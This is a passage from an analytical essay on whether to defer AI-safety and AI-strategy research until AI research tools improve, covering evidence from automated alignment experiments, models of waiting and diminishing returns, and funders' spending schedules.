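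Suppose agents produce 150 proposals, three of which are good. An accurate test picks out all three. Without a test, a reviewer who judges each proposal correctly 60% of the time will accept about two of the good proposals and 59 of the bad ones, so only 3% of the accepted proposals are good. If the agents produce ten times as many proposals, the reviewer accepts ten times as many of both kinds, and the proportion stays the same.

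The 60% is plausible. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The paper estimates that a human expert would agree 77% of the time. Even that figure comes from a benchmark that kept only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, after they had discussed their disagreements. At 77%, the imaginary reviewer would still accept about 34 bad proposals along with two good ones.

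A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. Better conditions might well help, since Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly. The accuracy of the experts' preferences is also uncertain, because nobody carried out all the proposals.

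To avoid relying on experts' opinions, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (*IdeaTaste*, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This method measures how well AI anticipates human research, not necessarily how good its ideas are, because a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against a model.

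A score also has to arrive quickly. Chen and colleagues could test each method in about half an hour, but they expect some more serious failures to appear only when a model works by itself for days. If one test took two days, five agents could complete only five tests in the 48 hours allowed, instead of the 150 or so they managed. The team worries that alignment research may speed up less than research on making AI more capable, where feedback is easier to get. Some dangerous behaviours have no test, because they are new or because weaker models hardly showed them.

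Answers to conceptual and strategic questions are among the hardest to check. Nobody has a test for whether AI systems can suffer, or for whether governments should divide up star systems in advance or leave them to whoever arrives first. People may not learn for centuries whether they gave a good answer, and they may never agree on what counts as one. The alignment experiments tested a kind of research whose results a computer could judge, so they only weakly support the hundredfold growth in capacity for AI strategy research that Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author expect.

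AI can still help with parts of such questions. A researcher who leaves the rules for space to later people can expect them to have excellent calculations of how fast a probe could travel, or how few resources one settlement would need to defend itself against another. They will also be able to search every past treaty in an afternoon. But she can't yet infer from the evidence that AI will be good at deciding which rule is fair, or at noticing that everyone has been asking the wrong question.

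The gap might also be short. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their tasks without telling the models how they would score the results. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and that of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. But if efficiency doubles every three months and vagueness only halves it, research on vague problems is only three months behind. This is the most encouraging interpretation for people who want to defer conceptual work, but it extrapolates far beyond the result. The tasks still had a correct score, which the researchers hid, and the models could build their own substitutes for it. They could not do that for a question about justice between galaxies.

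Anthropic describes another way the gap could close. If agents found good general methods of weak-to-strong supervision, developers could use them to train AI systems to evaluate "fuzzier" research, with people as the imperfect teachers. Progress on a problem that can be scored would then help with research that can't be scored. The mixed results on computer code and the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that such methods are not ready. The plan also raises the question of whether anyone can trust AI with its own alignment.

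### Does AI labour add to earlier work or multiply it?

Even if the tools become as good as people hope, early work may still be useful, depending on how AI labour combines with what people have already done.

In an additive model, AI does the same kind of work as earlier researchers, but far more of it. This model fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a chemist whose search for a drug matters only until AI can search much faster. The much larger amount of later work on the same question then makes the early work redundant, which is called obviation.

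In a multiplicative model, AI labour needs something to build on, such as a well-defined problem, a good test or a useful concept, and it achieves more when people have prepared more of these. Chen and colleagues envisage a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and people then refine what the agents find.

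A small example shows how much the models differ. Suppose people have done ten researcher-years of work on a problem, and one researcher is considering adding an eleventh. Later, AI either adds 1,000 researcher-years (the additive case) or multiplies all earlier work by 101 (the multiplicative case). These figures are invented so that the total without her is 1,010 in both cases. Suppose also that progress grows with the square root of total work, so that four times the work brings twice the progress.

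| | Total work without her | Total work with her | Progress she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labour | 10 | 11 | 0.15 |
| AI adds 1,000 years | 1,010 | 1,011 | 0.016 |
| AI multiplies earlier work by 101 | 1,010 | 1,111 | 1.55 |

If AI labour adds to a researcher's own, a year of her work is worth about a tenth of what it would have been worth without AI, but if AI labour multiplies hers, that year is worth ten times as much. A forecast of enormous amounts of AI research is therefore a reason for her to stop in the first case and to hurry in the second.

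The tenfold gain depends on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of total work. If each doubling of total work brought the same amount of progress instead, her year would be worth even less in the additive case, about a hundredth of its value without AI. In the multiplicative case, it would be worth exactly as much as without AI. So multiplication keeps later work from swamping early work, but it makes early work more valuable only if returns don't diminish too steeply.

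The August experiment contains evidence for both models. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so a human idea for fixing a specific failure gave no measurable benefit, as the additive model predicts.

But both groups had read the same survey of published research, so this comparison cannot show how much the literature as a whole helped. In a run on giving in to users, removing the survey reduced the distance closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The team ran each version only once, so the difference could be partly luck. Still, the agents' choices suggest that they relied heavily on earlier work. On giving in to users, 98% of their methods followed an approach published in 2023. On disguised harmful requests, their methods built on a 2024 discovery that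 a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. People had also created the public tests, and without them the agents would have had nothing to improve on.

The two models therefore seem to apply to different kinds of early work. A researcher who spent 2025 looking for the best training recipe against deception was doing work that agents could do a year later for $4 an hour. Building a good test of deception, or finding out how models represent it, would have given those agents something to use. The April experiment fits this pattern, since a few words of direction made nine agents much more productive. Anthropic draws the related conclusion that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

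There is less evidence about questions whose answers can't be scored. An early essay on space governance might add little to the thousands that AI will later write, or it might supply a distinction that makes the later ones worth reading. Most early essays will probably add little, and it is hard to tell in advance which will add more. AI had difficulty matching a human invention in Owen and Bye's test, which suggests that new concepts may keep their value longer than new applications of old ones.

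Even groundwork that AI would make more valuable can sometimes wait. If building a test takes six months and the agents that will use it are five years away, someone could start in four years, with better knowledge of which failures matter. Groundwork is urgent when it takes a long time, when other work depends on it, or when the agents already exist, as they do for the ten failures. AI may also learn to do some of the groundwork. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. If it worked, people building such tests by hand would be in the chemist's position.

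## How can one calculate whether waiting is better?

People who run large computer simulations faced a simple form of this choice decades ago. A group that buys a computer today may finish a long calculation later than a group that waits for a faster machine. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* calculates when waiting helps if the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and *Simulations* (2012) gives a shorter version of the calculation.

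Let τ be the number of years the job would take on today's machine and t the number of years the group waits. The result arrives after this many years:

t + τ × e^(−t/2.17)

Computers become e times (about 2.72 times) faster every 2.17 years. Waiting another month delays the start by a month, and it shortens the computing by more than a month only while the job would still take longer than 2.17 years. So the group should wait to start until the job would take 2.17 years. If a job would take ten years on today's machine, the group should start in 3.3 years and will finish 5.5 years from now. It should start a two-year job now.

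The same formula works for any tool that improves steadily. If AI tools doubled a researcher's speed every three months, the threshold would be 4.3 months instead of 2.17 years. She would start a two-year project after about seven months and finish it within a year of today. If the tools doubled her speed every 15 months, waiting the best length of time would save her about four days.

Most projects include some work that better tools don't speed up. Suppose half of the two-year project is interviews with officials, which take twelve months whatever software she has, and the other half is analysis, which gets twice as fast every three months. If she does the interviews first, the analysis will take less than a month by the time she reaches it, and she will finish in just under 13 months. If she waits for better tools before doing anything, she will finish later.

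### Moving one's own labour

A late simulation is still useful, but work on a danger may be worth nothing if it comes too late. The calculation for one person's labour therefore needs a term for the chance of missing the deadline. The following version is an illustration, with invented numbers. It uses three quantities:

- g is how many times as much a year of work achieves later, because of better tools.
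- k is how many times as relevant the work is later, because people understand the danger better.
- q is the chance that the later work still comes in time, assuming that work done today would have.

Waiting wins if g × k × q is greater than 1.

If later tools would triple the output of the researcher considering rules for settling space (g = 3), better knowledge would double the relevance of her work (k = 2), and she has a 90% chance of still being in time (q = 0.9), the product is 5.4 and she should wait. For someone who wants to test next year's AI models for hidden goals, the values might be g = 1.5, k = 1.2 and q = 0.4. The product is then 0.72, so he should start now.

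One can also use the rule to find how likely a missed deadline must be for waiting to be worse. Waiting breaks even when q, the chance of being in time, equals 1 / (g × k). If one takes Ord's 2014 guess at face value and thinks a year of later research is worth ten of today's, waiting is better unless the chance of being in time is below 10%. If later research is only one and a half times as good, waiting is worse once that chance falls below 67%.

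People usually can decide each year whether to wait another year, instead of choosing once between now and a fixed later date. If g × k grows by 30% a year and the opportunity has a 10% chance of closing each year, waiting a year multiplies the expected value of the work by 1.3 × 0.9, or 1.17, so waiting is better. If growth is 10% and the chance of closure is 15%, the multiplier is about 0.94, so it is better to begin now.

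For AI risks, these two rates tend to rise together, because rapid AI progress both improves research tools and brings the danger closer. A forecast of faster AI progress can therefore leave the answer unchanged, or even favour starting sooner. For a problem whose deadline doesn't depend on AI, such as an asteroid on a known path, the same forecast favours waiting.

The rule also assumes that a year of her work is worth the same however many other people are working on the problem. This is acceptable if she will be the only person working on it at either date, but it fails if she expects others to do a lot of work on it later.

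### Logarithmic returns

Work on a problem has diminishing returns if an extra year of work achieves less when the total is larger. Most calculations about deferral assume that these returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by the same amount.

Cotton-Barratt argues for this assumption on the grounds that we don't know how hard a problem is. Suppose solving it might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Then 100 years of work give a 25% chance of success, 1,000 years give 50%, and 10,000 years give 75%. An extra year adds about 0.1 percentage points when the total is 100 years and about 0.01 when it is 1,000. In general, the value of an extra year is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total number of researcher-years that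 people will put in before they need the solution.

Cotton-Barratt warns that different returns could substantially change his conclusions, and that people with some idea of a problem's difficulty should model it directly.

### When later work may make early work redundant

In a comment on *Which questions can't we punt?*, Ord agreed that the essay's argument would succeed if people knew which topics would receive more than a hundred times as much work before anyone needed the answers. But they don't know this, and he used logarithmic returns to calculate how much the uncertainty matters.

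Let p be the probability that a hundred times as much work arrives in time. With probability 1 − p, no appreciable extra work arrives, and a year of work today keeps its full value. With probability p the total is about a hundred times larger, and the year keeps a hundredth. On average, it keeps this fraction of its value:

(1 − p) + p/100

The same assumptions determine how much total effort a topic should get. In a simple example, two topics are equally important, but AI will never help with topic A and will swamp topic B with probability p. If people put a years of work into A and b years into B, an extra year is worth 1/a on A and about (1 − p)/b on B, ignoring its small value if AI swamps the topic. The best split makes these values equal, because otherwise people would gain by moving work to the topic where an extra year is worth more, so b = (1 − p) × a.

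| Chance p of a hundred times as much later work | Value that a year of early work keeps | Best total effort, compared with a topic that gets no later work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1% |

With 110 researchers and p at 90%, 100 should work on A and ten on B. This is why Ord treats the prospect of later work as a reason to discount B rather than exclude it, which would send all 110 to A. The work on B has only a 10% chance of being useful, but if it is, those ten will be nearly the only people who did any.

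An individual also has to consider her own abilities. Ord thinks the best project in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best in another. Suppose the researcher would achieve three times as much on space law as on anything more urgent. Her advantage outweighs the discount at p = 50% (3 × 0.505 ≈ 1.5) but not at 90% (3 × 0.109 ≈ 0.33). She should switch once p passes 67%. She should also consider how many people already work on the problem. If ten of the 110 researchers should be working on B, 40 is too many and three is too few.

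The proportional rule depends on logarithmic returns. With square-root returns, the value of an extra year of work on a topic rises more slowly as people leave it, so more people have to leave B before the two topics balance. At p = 90%, B should get only about 1% of the effort that A gets, which is close to a filter in practice. At p = 50%, B would still get about a quarter of A's effort.

How high p can reasonably go matters because moving from 90% to 99% cuts the value of early work by a further factor of five. Ord finds it hard to get above 90% for more than a few topics, partly because outsiders might not have access to the best AI. Cotton-Barratt accepts the arithmetic but thinks a higher figure could be safe to assume for some topics. He compares it to somebody before the industrial revolution predicting that people would be much better at thinking about space strategy by the time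 anyone went to the Moon.

Cotton-Barratt also doubted that a simple discount was the right approach. Early work on topic B is useful almost entirely in worlds where the AI help does not come, so the researcher should plan for those worlds and consider how much she could change in them. If a year of work there achieves twice what it would in an average world, early work at p = 90% keeps about 20% of its value instead of 11%. If everything in those worlds is going wrong for other reasons, early work could keep much less. Ord agreed that this was technically correct, but thought it was harder to apply when choosing a topic than when carrying out a project.

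Both also thought it could be important to make the AI help more likely to arrive. The formula allows a rough comparison between doing that and doing more work by hand. Suppose people have done ten researcher-years of work on a topic and AI would add 1,000. If p is 50%, raising it by one percentage point adds about as much expected progress as another year of work by hand. If p is already 90%, raising it by one point adds more than four times as much as another year by hand. Nobody has measured how much effort it takes to raise p by one point.

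Ord noted that he had considered only two outcomes, an overwhelming amount of later work or none. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance of no later work, a 40% chance that the total amount of work grows tenfold, and a 30% chance that it grows a hundredfold. A year of early work then keeps 0.3 + 0.04 + 0.003, or about 34%, of its value. The total grows about 34-fold on average, so dividing by that average would suggest that early work keeps only 3%. This is wrong because, under logarithmic returns, most of the value of early work comes from cases where little later work arrives. The mistake is easy to make, since forecasts usually give a typical or average amount of future AI labour.

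All of this assumes that AI labour adds to earlier work. If it multiplies that work instead, there is nothing to discount.

### Early and late arrival of AI

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt used the same kind of returns to compare preparing for an early arrival of AI with preparing for a late one. S stands for the problem of making AI safe if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years, and L for the same problem if it takes 20 to 70 years. For either problem X:

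- p(X) is the probability that people will face X.
- m(X) is the probability that one extra unit of work solves X.
- v(X) is the expected value of that unit, which is p(X) × m(X).

To estimate m(X) he used logarithmic returns. Let r(X) be all the relevant work that people will have done on X by the time they need a solution, and n(X) the relevance of work done today. Then m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X), and the comparison becomes:

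v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied the estimates. Their median estimate was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. Today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, because people could see that problem more clearly. The late problem would get ten times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 gives about 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one, even though most of the researchers thought AI would probably come late.

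This calculation leaves out the effect of today's work on how much work people do in future. Cotton-Barratt thought that unrealistic, so he built a growth model, in which work on each problem grows exponentially and the growth depends on the work already done. If somebody raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on.

Let h(X) be all the work on X up to now. An extra unit raises the total by the fraction 1/h(X), and under logarithmic returns a lasting increase of a given percentage is worth the same whenever people need the solution. The comparison is then simply:

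v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

By the median estimate, people had done three times as much work on the late problem as on the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, so extra work on the late problem was worth about one and a half times as much as extra work on the early one.

The models give different answers because they make different assumptions about future researchers. In the direct-work model, a researcher's own contribution to the late problem is small because so much work is done later. In the growth model, she helps bring about that later work, so the more of it there is, the more she has achieved. Both models are too extreme. Early papers attract some people to a field, which the direct-work model leaves out, but one more paper in 2015 doesn't make a field grow exponentially for 70 years, as the growth model implies. Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite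 directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

He concluded that work on the two problems had broadly similar value, since neither was worth several orders of magnitude more than the other. An unusually good opportunity to work on one would often be better than an ordinary opportunity to work on the other. He also thought work on the late problem was useful mainly for attracting attention and further work, and that people should design it with that in mind.

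These results rest on very few estimates. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and their answers ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. Five people estimated each of the other ratios without a discussion. Their answers for how much more work the late problem would receive were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. Replacing the median of 10 with the lowest answer, and changing nothing else, lowers the direct-work result from 3.3 to 0.46, so that it favours the late problem. The result is 0.12 with the lowest answer to every question and 153 with the highest. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

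The probabilities have changed since then. His "soon" ended in 2035, now nine years away. Someone who thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by then as in the following 50 years would use a ratio of 1 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-work model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both results now favour preparing for early arrival. But the other medians are out of date too. Much of the safety research since 2015 has concerned systems like the ones companies now sell. If people have done twice as much work on the early problem as on the late one, the growth model gives 0.5, which favours the late problem again.

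Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds a factor that Cotton-Barratt left out, the value of the future if AI doesn't take over. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well, so the note multiplies the reduction in risk by this value. It compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates by which AI might do all AI research and development. To estimate the future's value for each date, two of its authors each multiplied four probabilities, such as the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power. One estimated that a future without a takeover would be worth 29% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and the other estimated 54% more.

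Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to plan for 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this, but is less convinced that funders could, since they would struggle to spend large sums well in so little time.

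The two authors disagreed widely about the inputs. For 2027, one gave a 57% chance that people with good enough values hold power, and the other gave 16%. Their ratios are closer because each author compared their own figures across dates, which cancels out general optimism or pessimism. Even so, they wrote that they could have ranked 2027 highest if they had done the exercise on a different day.

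### A model of when to spend money

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built the Center on Long-Term Risk's spending model in October 2022. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money the effective altruism community had set aside for AI risk, which they estimated at about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

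The model follows three quantities. Their best guesses for how these change were as follows:

- Money, M, grows by 20% a year at first, falling to 8.5% later, minus whatever the funder spends.
- Research, R, increases each year by a^0.3, where a is that year's spending on it, and loses about 3% a year as it goes out of date.
- Influence, I, increases each year by b^0.2 × I^0.3 × c, where b is that year's spending on it and c falls as more groups compete for developers' attention. It loses about a quarter of its value a year.

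The powers 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns within a year. Doubling the research budget for one year buys only 23% more research, because 2^0.3 is 1.23, while spending the original budget in each of two years buys twice as much. So the funder loses a lot by saving everything to spend in one late year. Waiting still has some appeal because M grows, but AGI may arrive before the money is spent.

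Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

γ is the weight on research, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits the whole effort, so that excellent research achieves nothing if no developer will use it. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3.

The chance of success if AGI arrives, Q, follows an S-shaped curve:

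Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance, and l is how steep the curve is. At first extra preparedness helps little, then it helps a lot, then little again. Logarithmic returns have no such slow start. Finally, let f(t) be the probability that AGI arrives in year t, and d a yearly discount, set at 2%, mainly for other disasters that would make the work useless. The funder chooses the spending in every year to make U as large as possible:

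U = the sum over all years of Q(t) × f(t) × e^(−d × t)

Cook and Corlouer solved this numerically for nine cases. The table shows the average share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
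| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

Their figures for some of the hard cases vary slightly across the text, but the range is always roughly 5% to 35%. They estimated that the community was then spending at most 3% a year.

The hard cases differ most because of the S-shaped curve. A funder at the flat bottom of the curve gains little from a small amount of extra preparedness. It can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part if AGI is decades away, but not if AGI is likely by 2030. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an older, more extreme model in which people survive if they have done enough research by the time AGI arrives and otherwise go extinct. In that model, the best plan is to spend nothing on research yet if AGI is very unlikely within the decade.

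The best schedule was at least 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year with medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but only about 1.6% better with high difficulty and a 2050 median. A month after publication, Cook added a simulation in which nearly all of the inputs were uncertain at once. The best constant rate was then 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than 35%, though still above what the community was spending.

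Cook and Corlouer also built an alternative model that comes closer to Ord's distinction between growth and object-level work. In it, the funder has a stock of things that can grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use it up to produce direct work that soon goes out of date. In the early years, the funder should use no more than about 3% of this stock a year on direct work if the median arrival is in 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is in 2030. Their work therefore supports both spending more money early and leaving most direct work until later, which is consistent if much of the early money goes to training people and building organisations.

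### A warning before AGI arrives

The main results assume that AGI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can quickly spend some of its remaining money. With six months' warning and 10% of the money spent in that time, U was 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of the money spent, it was 56% higher. If U had been 0.30 without a warning, it would rise to about 0.41 in the first case and 0.47 in the second.

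In the model, the prospect of a warning raised the best rate of spending before the warning as well. This surprised the researchers, because such a prospect might seem to favour saving. The result probably arises because the model assumes that last-minute work builds on earlier work. Doubling the research done beforehand made spending on research after the warning 23% more productive.

The exact percentages deserve little trust, because this part of the model has a flaw. The model raises research spending before the alarm to the power of 0.3. For spending after the alarm, Cook suggested a power of 0.05, because he expected that extra money would then buy hardly any extra research. But with two different powers, the comparison between early and late spending depends on the unit of money, which it shouldn't. If $100 million is counted in millions, spending it before the alarm produces about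 three times as much research as spending it afterwards, but if it is counted in single dollars, the ratio is a hundred.

### What the 2022 model leaves out

Cook spent "at least five minutes" on each of his guesses for the roughly 40 inputs, and sometimes no more. He and Corlouer encouraged people to enter their own figures and published the code for doing so.

They thought the model's greatest weakness was its treatment of research that other people pay for. If there is little such research, the funder can ignore it, and if there is a great deal, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. Their calculation therefore leaves out almost entirely the chance that later work will make early work redundant, which is central to Ord's. Users can raise the discount rate to allow for this chance, or make research during the alarm period very productive to represent AI assistants, but the published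 results include neither adjustment. The funder in the model also cannot delay AGI, however much influence it buys.

The answer also depends on assuming a single funder. When there are several, each has to guess how the others will react. If a large foundation announces that it will spend heavily this year, a smaller one may reasonably keep its money for later, even though the best schedule for their combined funds has not changed.

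The model's arrival dates and funding figures are both out of date. In October 2022, a median of 2030 counted as short, because the community forecast on Metaculus had a median of 2040. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook attributed to the effective altruism community, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after the model came out. The model assumes that money grows smoothly in proportion to the existing amount, so it leaves out the risk of a sudden loss like this one. For a funder in 2022 who was waiting for money to grow, that risk was a much better reason to spend early than any in the equations.

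### Spending models from 2026

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) considers how quickly to give away the money in his own charitable fund. He thinks early gifts can compound and late gifts benefit from better information. Since he does not know which matters more, he would give equal amounts every year if he knew when his money would stop mattering. If that were in five years he would give 20% a year, and if it were in ten he would give 10%. If both are equally likely, he applies each plan to half the money, which means giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

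He repeats this for a range of possible dates with a median of seven years, and finds that he should give about 20% of the starting amount in the first year and less each year after that. If he were certain of seven years, he would give only 14% in the first year. Uncertainty raises the figure because the best gifts are so large if the date is early, just as the cases with little later work dominate Ord's calculation.

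Dickens assumes, rather than calculates, that the advantages of giving early and late roughly balance, so his model is useful for spreading money over uncertain dates but can't show whether waiting is better. It also leaves out investment returns. A commenter thought funds that bet on AI might return 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that a few very good years are not evidence that such returns will continue, and that he generally assumes 5%.

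That disagreement is much larger for the richest donors. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss why a large donor might expect to multiply its money by 10 to 100 before or during an intelligence explosion, and then hire almost unlimited numbers of AI workers. Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. She and her colleagues put the figure at 30% to 50%.

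Her main argument uses the same idea as logarithmic returns, that the value of a gift depends on its share of the total. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding, or wait until the $1 billion grows to $10 billion. Other future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so the $100 billion a year that she expects them to give would also grow tenfold, to $1 trillion. Waiting would therefore reduce the donor's share from 50% to 1%.

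Cheap AI workers do not make waiting the better choice in this calculation, because everyone's money buys more research. If every dollar buys a hundred times as much, the donor's share of the research is still 1%. Under logarithmic returns, better tools help a donor only if others are slow to use them or spend their money on something else. Forethought does mention a period when philanthropists who adapt faster than large institutions can find bargains.

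Carol N's conclusion depends on how much of that trillion goes to the donor's own problem. If only 2% does, others give $20 billion and the donor's $10 billion is a third of the total. Waiting then reduces the donation's impact much less, and a moderate advantage in choosing projects could offset that loss. She also argues that giving now lets organisations grow and donors learn from results, both of which take time. MacAskill and Davidson share part of this concern. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill worries that it might fail altogether if large-scale philanthropy requires a long series of real-world lessons that AI cannot speed up.

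Another new model, in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), covers how an AI company divides its computing power over an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At the start, the company uses 50% to make AI more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. A regulator can move some of the customers' share to safety. Gan finds that this extra safety work should get more computing power, relative to customers, early in the period than later.

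Cook and Corlouer counted preparedness only at the moment AGI arrives. In Gan's model, the danger continues throughout the period, and each piece of safety knowledge reduces all the danger that remains. A discovery that cuts monthly risk by 10% cuts the total by 10% if the company makes it at the start, but by only 5% if half of the danger has already passed. If safety work is concentrated early and customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting estimate. Gan based these figures on judgments about risk, so they describe a scenario rather than make a forecast.

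The case for working early in that period weakens if the productivity of safety research rises fast enough as AI improves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the related question of when to pause AI development for safety work, and allows for rising productivity. It draws on a model by Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one.

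## When would later be too late?

A researcher should not wait for tools that will make her a hundred times as productive if her later work would have less than a 1% chance of arriving in time. For some problems the chance is close to zero, because something irreversible will happen first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several mechanisms that can cause this, most of them much older than AI.

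### Problems that arrive before the tools

A problem may arise before the AI that could solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of AI that affects how a whole society reasons. People might well be able to use AI to mislead the public on a large scale before governments can use it to deal with the consequences.

An early problem means the work can't wait only if the damage lasts. If millions of people believe false rumours for three years until better fact-checking corrects them, much of the harm has been repaired. But if a small group used AI to take complete control of a country halfway through an intelligence explosion, it would also control the more powerful AI that came afterwards, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance of power.

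People can sometimes delay a problem until better help is available. For example, countries could agree that nobody may send probes to settle other stars for now, or without wide approval. They could sign the agreement without knowing how to share out the galaxy, and it would give them time to get superintelligent advice on that harder question. A researcher who is thinking of leaving space law to later people could therefore leave most of it and still work on the temporary ban.

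### Rules that outlast the people who made them

The best chance to influence a problem sometimes comes long before the problem itself. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has been in force, nearly unchanged, for almost 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that countries were likely to make the next major agreements on space by about 2027. If those last as long, they will still apply in the 2080s, and companies may be mining asteroids under rules that diplomats wrote without advice from superintelligent AI. Countries are also now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later.

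Early rules tend to persist because people come to depend on them. A company that has spent $10 billion on a mine under one set of rules will resist a new set, and governments that benefit from a treaty can refuse to amend it.

But some early rules fail. France, England and the Netherlands ignored the line that Spain and Portugal drew in 1494. The 1967 treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space but does not clearly settle who owns material mined there. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its companies own what they extract. An early rule is therefore more likely to matter if the countries that will be strongest later have accepted it and it is clear on the point they will disagree about. Nearsightedness makes that point hard to predict decades ahead.

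### Work that takes years with any tools

Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. With its help, drafting the text may take an afternoon, but ministers would still have to meet, consult their parliaments and decide whether they trust each other.

Official schedules can hold up even urgent decisions. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency use of Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance, a notice period that a better computer would not have shortened. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this requirement may have caused the delay.

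Elections and appointments cause longer delays. A US president who takes office in January 2029 will normally serve until January 2033. If superintelligence arrives in 2031, voters will have chosen the president in November 2028, based on what they knew then. The president's advisers will also rely partly on what they learned before the intelligence explosion began, because people may not be able to learn fast enough during it.

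MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological change of the last hundred years happening at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have about a tenth as much time to think about each change. They also calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, one of the negotiators, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

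Hospitals and water companies are already short of time to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Even if a hospital could use the same AI as its attackers to find the flaws in its own systems, it would still have to test every repair and install it without switching off equipment that patients depend on.

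### Serial depth

Research can also take a long time however many people help, because each step may depend on the one before. Ord calls this serial depth. In the same way, the builders of a skyscraper have to finish the structure of one storey before they can start the next. A danger that requires a lot of new and deep research might involve a long series of steps that have to be done in order.

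A simple formula shows why more researchers may not help much. Let S be the number of years the dependent steps take, P the researcher-years of other work that people can divide among themselves, and N the number of researchers. If they do the divisible work after the dependent steps, the project takes this many years:

S + P/N

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, S is 8 and P is 40.

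| | Years for dependent steps | Years for the other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 researchers | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,000 researchers | 8 | 0.04 | 8.04 |
| 10 researchers, each ten times as fast | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
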